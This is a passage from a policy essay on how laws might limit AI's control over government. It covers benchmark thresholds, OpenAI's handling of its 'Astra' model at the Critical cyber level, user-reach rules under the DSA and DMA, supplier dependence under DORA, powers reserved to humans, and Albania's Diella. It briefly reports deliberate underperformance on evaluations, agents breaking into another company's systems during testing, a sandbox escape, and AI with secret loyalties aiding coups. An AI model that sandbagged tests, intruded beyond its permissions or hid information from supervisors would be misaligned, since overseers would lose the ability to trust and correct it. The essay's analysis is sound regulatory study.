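The ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, but one result shows how a test can miss a capable model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the test set-up, and their study was only a proof of concept. A regulator who relied on the score would have exempted the model at the first step.

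A developer could also make its system score low on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator got much better performance with the same methods. They also expect reputation to deter cheating, since customers read low scores as a sign of a poor product. That should deter a company selling on the open market, but it would do less to deter a contractor whose only customer is a ministry that has already tried the product, or a developer that keeps a model for its own use.

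### Fixed and moving reference models

The choice of reference model affects the outcome far more than the choice of weights. Suppose ten suppliers offer models to ministries, and the best model scores 100 in the first year and gains 20 points a year. The other nine trail it by 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 points. One version of the law fixes its reference score at 90. Another raises it each year to stay 10 points below the best model. All these numbers are invented.

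| Year | Best model's score | Models covered, frozen reference | Models covered, moving reference | Best exempt model, moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 140 | 7 | 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 9 | 3 | 140 |
| 5 | 180 | 10 | 3 | 160 |

By the fifth year, the frozen reference covers all ten models on the market. If a score of 90 is enough to run a benefits office without human help, all ten can do so by then, and the law is right to cover them. This coverage looks excessive, however, if the law was meant to single out a few leading companies.

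The moving reference keeps the regulator's workload steady at three models. In the second year, however, the best exempt model is as capable as the best model of the first year, and by the fifth year the best exempt model is 60 points above that level. The law still covers "the most advanced models", but ministries can buy exempt systems far more powerful than any it covered in the first year.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose setting the threshold by a reference model that changes over time, because the AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models. They would review the threshold every six months and expect it to rise, which would release some models from the extra duties. They used GPT-4o as the example for February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Using o1-preview, the nearest model in their table, would cut the number of covered models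 from nine to two.

A legislature could use a frozen reference for rules about what a ministry may delegate and a moving one for duties on the leading developers. The frozen reference would be harder to maintain than it sounds. The capability score depends on which models are in the table, so a statute couldn't simply specify a score of 0.99. Whenever the authority replaced a benchmark, it would have to run the old reference model on the new benchmark, and the developer might have withdrawn that model by then.

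A limit could also be set relative to human ability, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed for superintelligence in November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one yardstick, but gave no number for the limit. Like training compute, perplexity probably indicates little about whether officials could overrule a model.

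### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

Some developers already apply capability thresholds to themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could create a new kind of threat, and the safeguards must then cover development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

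Several of these levels are defined by comparison with a fixed past year. For biological weapons, High means giving a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, one definition of Critical is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If models keep improving, all the leading ones will probably reach these levels.

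OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reached Critical about seven months later. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

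On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Without waiting to be sure, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. The pauses were a response both to Astra's test results and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

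The firm finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and that it found previously unknown flaws in both. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the host machine, and it raised an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system.

By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run, and it released Astra on 3 September. The public version came with extra monitoring and refused more cyber requests, while OpenAI initially reserved the advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The Critical level therefore led to several weeks of delay and a set of safeguards, but it didn't keep the model off the market.

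OpenAI controlled all of these decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of its staff reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership, with oversight from a board committee. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. A law could copy the levels and give the decisions to a regulator. It could also copy the rule that "cannot rule out" is enough for temporary precautions, which is a sensible way to handle uncertain test results.

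The Astra case also shows that safeguards against dangerous capabilities can leave the developer with more power over others. The restriction denied most outsiders the most powerful cyber functions, but OpenAI still had them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new monitoring may wrongly flag legitimate activity as misuse or unauthorized behavior and stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a ministry ran its casework on Astra, OpenAI's monitoring could stop that work.

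### Tests for political power

Three of the abilities that researchers test are fairly directly relevant to control of government. A very persuasive system could influence voters or the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Strong cyber abilities could let a faction read a ministry's files, disable its systems or seize military equipment. Automated AI research could give one developer a lead that no rival or regulator could close, as happens in the Apex AI story.

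OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for cyber operations and self-improvement, but the harms it covers are mostly physical or economic. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A supplier that gradually gained a veto over a tax office would cause neither. The framework also tracks a danger only if it takes effect at once or cannot be remedied. Dependence that builds slowly fails the first condition and might not meet the second until it was too late to act.

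Persuasion has become less prominent in OpenAI's safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The objection to a persuasion threshold can't be only that persuasion is hard to measure, since Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, tested AI systems against debate champions and professional canvassers.

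None of OpenAI's tracked categories covers taking or holding political power. Recital 111 doesn't mention a threshold for political power either; it bases systemic risk on a model's general capabilities and its reach in the EU market. Raman and colleagues selected eight categories of intolerable risk, including loss of human oversight, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption, but not the capture of government. They do criticise capability-based lists for leaving out slow, systemic effects such as the deterioration of democratic norms.

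A legislature could try to write its own test. Evaluators might, for example, give a system a year of an agency's past cases and check whether it could handle them all without help. They might also give it a supervisor who sometimes makes mistakes and see whether it hides information to influence the supervisor's decisions. Such tests would show whether officials could hand over the work and whether the system would resist correction, but not whether the agency had kept the staff to take the work back. Even a weak model might control an office that had dismissed everyone else, while a much stronger one might have no control over an office that used it only for a second opinion.

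### Tests that stop working

Capability tests quickly become too easy, which is a serious problem for any law that relies on them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A legislature that had chosen the test at its launch to measure a distant danger could have used it for little more than a year.

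A fixed threshold still works when a test is saturated. If a law covers every model that scores above 50%, it covers a model that scores 98%. Saturation becomes a problem when the law has to distinguish between very capable models, as it must if its threshold is set relative to the leading models or if it has a second, stricter level.

A test can also turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified was in the basket of tests that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had marking that rejected correct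 solutions. Prior exposure inflates scores and could bring harmless models under a law, while faulty marking lowers scores and could let capable models escape it. A company contesting its designation could cite either problem in court.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The measure has no maximum score, but METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a statute set its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a standard working week, nobody could currently establish reliably which models had reached it.

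Even a sound test may underestimate what a system can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could underperform without being detected when evaluators told it to.

Defenders of capability thresholds reply that regulators can renew the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method replaces saturated benchmarks with new ones every six months. OpenAI has renewed tests much faster. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to the material had contaminated the result, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. The change log of OpenAI's system card for Astra (2026) shows that the company also updated some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of release.

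This is a good answer for an organisation with OpenAI's staff and money. A public authority would have a harder time, partly because it wants a test to have features that conflict. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public benchmarks so that developers can check their own models, but public questions leak into training data. They allow for hidden tests as a remedy. But a developer that can't see the test can't tell in advance whether the law will cover its model, so the method loses the easy self-checking that was one of its advantages.

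Harder tests also cost more. Suppose a regulator wants 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours, and pays for one attempt at each task to check how long it takes. That comes to 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later, and the same exercise would take 32,000 hours. A regulator that couldn't afford this would have to rely on developers' own tests, which would give each developer a large say in whether the law applied to it.

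## Limits triggered by reach and dependence

An AI system has no power over public decisions until people act on what it produces. Exposure thresholds therefore determine which AI systems a rule covers by how many people or institutions use them, or by how badly those users would manage without them. Such a threshold could cover an old, mediocre model that processes all of a country's benefit claims and exclude a far better one that nobody uses.

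An exposure threshold should also go out of date more slowly than a count of operations or a test score. A threshold of 45 million users represents the same number of people whether a model took 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train, and a model's share of the population can't exceed 100% however much AI advances. But a regulator can't measure use or dependence until late, when correction is expensive, as Collingridge's dilemma describes.

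### Reach in the EU AI Act

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. Five concern the model itself, including its size, training data and benchmark results, and two concern its use. One of these two is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure. The other is whether the model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the Commission must presume once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

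The presumption at 10,000 business users has less effect than the one at 10^25 operations, which triggers the systemic-risk duties unless the provider can rebut it. A provider with 10,000 business users has met one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still weigh the others before deciding whether those duties apply.

The number also suits public administration poorly because it doesn't reflect how much each customer depends on the model. A firm that opened an account and forgot about it counts as much as a bank that runs its lending on the model. A supplier to twenty ministries in each of the 27 member states would have only 540 customers, even if none of those ministries could operate without it.

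It is unclear whether reach alone could ever be enough. Recital 111 allows reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the Act formally defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, consider a reach criterion legally feasible. Their study is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position either. Röttger and colleagues also found that the third draft of the Act's code of practice deliberately concentrated on the most capable models, and listed risks to democratic processes only among the other risks that a provider might consider.

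### Small biases and many users

Röttger and colleagues count only direct interaction as reach, where people give a model inputs and it responds. They are concerned with slight biases in what a chat assistant tells people and how it frames a subject. One conversation may barely affect a person's opinion, but a widely used model has millions of conversations.

A model doesn't need to be especially capable for its reach to matter. If an assistant has 45 million users and its slant on some question changes the mind of one in a thousand, it sways 45,000 people. A far more persuasive model that sways one user in ten, but has only 10,000 users, sways 1,000. These rates are invented for illustration. The effects add up only because they all push in the same direction. If the same users were spread across twenty assistants with different slants, the effects would partly cancel out.

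One of the study's examples is a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. The developer of such a model could, perhaps unintentionally, weaken public support for a law that would limit the developer.

Röttger and colleagues argue that the harms from a model's reach are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but "almost certainly materialising right now", because they arise from ordinary use and the models already have huge audiences. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. They also don't estimate how far any assistant has shifted opinion, so their confidence that the harms are already occurring rests on the number of users and the plausibility of the mechanism.

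### Counting users each month

To measure reach, Röttger and colleagues would have providers report three numbers for each model every month:

- registered users of the provider's websites and apps
- unique internet addresses, for people who use those websites and apps without registering
- users of its application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model

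Each count would include only users who had sent more than a set number of requests that month, so that people who tried the model once wouldn't inflate the total. The authority would add up each model's counts across all its providers. "Provider" here means anyone who gives people access to a model, including a company that runs somebody else's model on its internal network.

The API count alone would be far too low. If a firm builds a chatbot for two million people on another company's model, that company sees one API user. The proposal would therefore require the firm to report its two million users. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

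They reject surveys because the AI Act regulates models, and people who know they use ChatGPT seldom know which model and version answered them. A regulator would also have to survey a large, representative sample almost every month to see when a model crossed the threshold or fell back below it. Public data such as downloads, news coverage and academic citations would be cheaper, but they measure a model's popularity rather than its use and can't isolate users in the EU, and some are easy to manipulate. The regulator would therefore depend on the companies' own figures, as it does for training compute, though it could require an audit.

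Röttger and colleagues give only rough estimates for the study's two thresholds. They expect that a provider would have to report once it had some thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers, and that reach would count towards systemic risk only once a model had millions of users. Nobody has good enough data to be more exact, so they suggest starting the reports several months before settling the numbers.

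These counts could become less reliable for two reasons. Developers often replace their models and may divide one product's users among several versions, so a product with 40 million users could run on models that each stay below the threshold. User counts also miss how much work each person gives to software agents. An official whose agents send 100,000 requests a month counts as one user, and so does a colleague who asks for help with a few letters. As agents take over more work, the same number of users will account for more and more decisions.

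### The people and places left out

Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, where someone encounters a model's output without using the model, such as by reading an AI-written article or receiving an automated decision. They argue that counting it would put every internet user within reach of the major models, so the measure would no longer distinguish one model from another.

Counting only the people who use a model directly is sensible for a study of chat assistants, but it leaves out most of what matters for control over governance. If a tax office uses a model to decide two million appeals, the model's reach includes only the few hundred staff who operate it, not the two million taxpayers.

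A narrower rule could include these people again without covering the whole internet. A legislature could count only people about whom a public body had used a system to make a decision. Agencies already number their case files, so they could count these people more easily than a company could estimate how many people had read AI-written news.

The study also leaves out models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, to concentrate on the number of users. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pose systemic risk because of where an organisation deploys it, and describe this as an alternative conception of reach. A model that advises thirty people in a cabinet office might influence more public decisions than one that gives recipes to thirty million users. A count of outside users would also miss a model that its developer kept entirely for itself.

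### A tenth of the population

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies a reach threshold to online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the figure to keep it at a tenth. This relative threshold depends on population rather than on the leading company's size, so one company's growth can't release its competitors from their duties.

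ChatGPT has crossed the threshold. Its search feature had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU as of October 2024 and averaged 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Williams and Meijer's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* reported in April 2026, when the Commission was still assessing the figures, that the average for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It is the first chatbot in the regime, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

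The threshold was easy to apply, but the procedure was slow. A six-month average lags behind fast growth, so ChatGPT search had probably passed 45 million monthly users while the published average was still 41.3 million. The designation came about ten months after OpenAI reported 120.4 million, and the additional duties begin only in January 2027. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, over four times the threshold and roughly two-fifths of the EU's population.

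Much of the delay came from the question of how to classify ChatGPT under the DSA, which covers platforms and search engines and was drafted without chatbots in mind. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two, because it searches the web but also stores users' inputs and hosts custom versions that users have made. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* also calls it a "hybrid service", and places it in the search category because it can answer prompts by searching the web.

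It remains unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that there is more room for supervision, because the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and the chat function might qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

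The user count has the same problem. Under the DSA, a search engine's active users are people who submit a query and see information that the service has indexed and presented. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a finding that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, and they note that ChatGPT determines when to search. OpenAI could therefore lower its official number of users by having ChatGPT answer more questions from what it learned in training, although just as many people would rely on it. Lorente and Gardhouse would avoid this by treating answers from training as search too.

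Designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. It doesn't limit how many people may use ChatGPT, whereas some media laws cap a broadcaster's share of the audience.

### Gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes closer to a cap, because it forbids certain conduct by companies that control access to a market. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

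- its annual EU turnover has been at least €7.5 billion for three years, or its market value averaged at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same core service in three or more member states
- that service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- the service has met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years

Gatekeepers must, for example, let users take their data elsewhere and may not combine personal data from different services without consent. A ministry that could move its records and instructions to another AI supplier would be harder to pressure, so similar duties would suit a limit on dependence.

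The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, listed seven gatekeepers and 23 core services, none of them a standalone AI service. The regulation, known as the Digital Markets Act (DMA), applies only to the types of service it lists, and generative AI isn't one of them. According to the Commission's *DMA Review*, AI that is integral to a designated service is already covered, and the Commission will consider whether other AI services count as virtual assistants, a type the DMA does list. Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*, reported that by June large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine still described a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT as a future possibility, now more plausible because the DMA lists search engines.

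The three-year condition is meant to identify companies with a lasting position, but three years is a long time in AI. ChatGPT search first exceeded 45 million users in 2025, so the presumption could not apply to it before 2028. The Commission can act sooner by opening a market investigation and judging the company's position directly. In November 2025 it opened such investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing services, neither of which met the numerical thresholds. User counts can miss dependence on services such as cloud computing, because a person who visits a website seldom knows whose servers it runs on.

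### Measuring who cannot do without a supplier

Financial regulators have gone further than platform regulators in measuring dependence. If many banks rely on the same technology company, its failure could stop them all at once. Yet the company isn't a bank, and bank regulators traditionally had no authority over it.

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. There is no numerical threshold, but the Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It must also consult the financial regulators. Once it designates a supplier, the regulators can set rules for that supplier, investigate it, and limit what it provides to financial firms if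 it breaks the rules. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, and a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has produced designations more quickly. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three European financial supervisory authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider how widely the effects of a supplier's failure would spread, how important its client firms are and whether those firms use it for critical functions. They also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, including the cost and difficulty of moving data elsewhere. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and SAP.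 None was a specialist AI developer, though several sell access to AI models.

Under DORA, a supervisor can inspect a designated supplier, recommend changes and penalise it for withholding information. As a last resort, national authorities can require a bank to suspend or stop using the service. This effectively caps dependence by binding the customer rather than the supplier.

Both regimes apply only to suppliers to finance, so neither covers an AI company's work for government. A legislature could adapt DORA's method fairly easily by requiring each ministry to register its AI contracts, the functions that rely on them, how long it could carry on without each supplier and how long it would take to replace one. A pensions office that could work by hand for five days but would need 200 days to install another system would have a gap of 195 days. The law could set a maximum gap for essential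 functions, and the ministry would have to keep trained staff or a second supplier to stay within it. The law would state the maximum in days, so it would mean the same thing however capable the models became.

Applying these rules to government raises two difficulties. Under DORA, the authorities that designate suppliers are judging other organisations' dependence. A government that designated its own AI supplier would be admitting that it had let itself become dependent, and might prefer not to, so an audit office that answers to parliament would be better placed to decide. The second difficulty is that the financial rules deal mainly with outages. A supplier that never failed but quietly steered officials' decisions would pass every resilience test, and its reliability would give the ministry less reason to keep an alternative.

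Canada already classifies automated decision systems within government. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires a federal department to complete a scored questionnaire before it uses such a system and to publish the result. The score places the system in one of four levels according to how much its decisions affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long the effects last. Level I decisions have minor effects that can soon be reversed, while the effects at Level IV are very serious and permanent. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision and the department must have a backup in case the system becomes unavailable.

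The directive covers systems that an AI company supplies to government, but it places the duties on the department, which also assesses itself. It does not consider a supplier's total reach across government, so a company could supply fifty departments with a Level II system each and face no more scrutiny than a company that supplied one department. The directive also uses "reversible" more narrowly than a limit on control over governance would. A refused permit counts as reversible if the applicant can get it later, even if no one left in the department could assess applications without the system.

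### What user counts leave out

A common objection to reach thresholds is that the number of users does not show what a system does. A homework assistant and a propaganda tool can have the same reach. Röttger and colleagues accept this limitation because they assume the authority will know nothing about the content of people's conversations.

Defenders of user thresholds can answer, as defenders of compute thresholds do, that the count is only a filter. Under the DSA, for example, once a service passes 45 million users, the company must examine the service's effects on elections and public debate, and the Commission gains powers to investigate. But as with compute, this answer doesn't address the systems the filter misses, which here are those with a few powerful users.

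For government, counting functions would work better than counting people. A rule could apply to any system that contributes to more than a set share of the decisions under a particular law, such as a quarter of asylum rulings, or that an agency could not replace within a set time. The share test would cover a small contractor with a single customer but not an ordinary chatbot, however popular. Someone would still have to define what counts as contributing to a decision. A system that only sorts files recommends nothing, but if officials nearly always start at the top of the pile and run out of time before the bottom, the sorting influences which people get an answer.

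## Powers reserved to humans and outcomes forbidden outright

Limits based on size, capability or exposure all require measurement. A legislature can avoid this by naming a decision that only a human may make, or a result that nobody may use AI to bring about. For example, a rule that only the president may order a nuclear launch means the same thing whether the president is advised by a simple program or by a system that outperforms the general staff.

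A rule that reserves a power to humans or forbids an outcome outright has no capability threshold, so no one can avoid it by using a weaker system. A ban on using AI to seize power applies to a president's office that copies a free model as well as to the largest developer, and a court can apply it whatever system the accused used. Such rules also avoid the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. A parliament that reserves asylum appeals to human judges is deciding who ought to judge people, so it doesn't need evidence that the software has done harm, and it can act easily while the judges are still in their posts.

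### What governments already reserve

American procurement law has long reserved some work for public employees, though its drafters were worried about contractors rather than AI. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 calls a function inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The White House budget office's Policy Letter 11-01 (2011) explains the doctrine and lists examples such as commanding troops, controlling prosecutions, setting agency policy and awarding contracts. An agency must also reserve unlisted work for federal employees if it involves discretion that commits the government to one of several courses of action, unless existing policy already limits the choice and officials meaningfully oversee it.

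The policy letter addresses the risk that officials will sign whatever they receive. It warns agencies against letting a contractor's work come so close to the finished product that it pre-empts the official's decision, and tells them to keep enough staff of their own to stay in control of critical functions. Both instructions would suit AI well. But it is unclear how the doctrine applies when a federal employee runs a supplier's model, because on paper the employee is performing the function. The budget office can also rewrite its letter without asking Congress.

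Germany has a similar rule about discretion that applies directly to machines. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority that must refuse a licence to anyone under 18 could therefore automate the refusal, if another law allowed it. But if an authority may waive a fee in cases of hardship, an official has to decide whether to do so.

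Section 35a doesn't depend on how well a machine could judge hardship, so its limit still applies as models improve. But like Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, it restricts only full automation. A system may assess the hardship and draft the ruling as long as an official issues it. Parliament could also allow more automation by removing discretion from other laws, for example by replacing "may waive the fee" with "must waive the fee if income is below €15,000".

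The best-known power reserved to humans in international politics is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in one sentence the need to maintain human control over that decision. The statement isn't a treaty, has no means of verification and doesn't define control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The word "informing" matters because, under the Lima wording, a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning keeps control of the decision even if software alone judged that the missiles were real.

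Some American states have instead denied AI systems legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment. North Dakota and Utah have passed similar laws. These laws stop an AI system from owning property or suing in its own name, but they don't affect developers, since companies are already legal persons. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires the company to follow an algorithm, and then withdraw as its last member. A ban on AI personhood wouldn't clearly prevent that, because the company would be the legal person.

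### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closer than any other country to giving software a public office. The software, Diella, began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that he had promised it would manage and award all public tenders and keep them entirely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how humans would supervise it.

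Diella had much less legal authority than its title suggested. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, and did not appoint it to an office. According to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, Rama later said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. If an official can reject Diella's analysis and award the contract to someone else, the official still holds the power to decide. It is unclear how many tenders, if any, Diella has decided.

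Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the virtual minister, made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Prosecutors have since put the head of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy under house arrest. Digi24 reports that the allegations range from rigging public tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from one. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That goes further than the reported allegations, which concern the people who ran the agency and not anything Diella produced. Still, the allegations show why it matters who controls a system meant to replace corrupt officials. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that AI could become a black box that centralises power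 if the people introducing it lack integrity.

A civil lawsuit also shows who remained answerable. Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her face and voice, sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that her contract covered only e-Albania and ended on 31 December 2025. Flash's *Αλβανίδα ηθοποιός κατά Ράμα* adds that she wants €1 million and that the government calls the claim nonsense. Rama has continued to promote AI in government, and in September 2026 he announced a national AI programme and compulsory AI training for public officials, according to Albanian Insider Agency's *RAMA SHPALL PLANIN PËR AI* (2026).

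A law allowing only humans to be ministers would have denied Diella its title but changed little else, because the same software could have scored the same bids as a procurement tool. To reserve the power itself to humans, the law would have to require that named officials award the contracts and choose the criteria the software uses to score bids.

### Outcomes that nobody may bring about

A rule that forbids an outcome also covers people who hold no office and software that has no official role. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends rules of this kind because AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup normally requires. It identifies three main dangers: AI workforces that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

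They want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to write them into model specifications and government contracts. Developers should also audit models for secret loyalties and protect them from tampering, including by the company's own senior staff. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Somebody has to keep measuring how much is enough, because a coup might take two battalions one year and a few hundred drones a few years later.

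The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists a few things Claude must never do, whoever gives the instruction, including Anthropic. One is helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. Anthropic compares Claude's refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. For less flagrant cases, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh whether the power is gained through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether its holders act openly.

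This test could cover a takeover in which nobody gets hurt. A supplier that secretly tilted a government's economic forecasts would fail on openness and probably on accountability. But the constitution is a company's training document, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Anthropic can amend it, and exempts some models built for specialised uses. The prohibition covers only Claude's own actions, so it doesn't require Claude to stop someone else's coup.

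*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making a similar duty part of the law. Developers would design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including basic constitutional and criminal law, and governments would use only agents that meet this standard for important work. The law could place duties on an agent without giving it any rights, so the proposal is compatible with the state laws against AI personhood. It would also give autonomous weapons something like a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders.

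Law-following AI offers less protection against a lawful transfer of power. If a parliament votes to let a system decide planning appeals, or a minister delegates casework under an ordinary contract, an agent that obeys the law will do the work. The proposal also depends on an authoritative interpretation of the law. A leader who controls the constitutional court could get a ruling in his favour, and the agents would then help him.

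### A ban on superintelligence

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed banning the most powerful AI systems themselves, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. They defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

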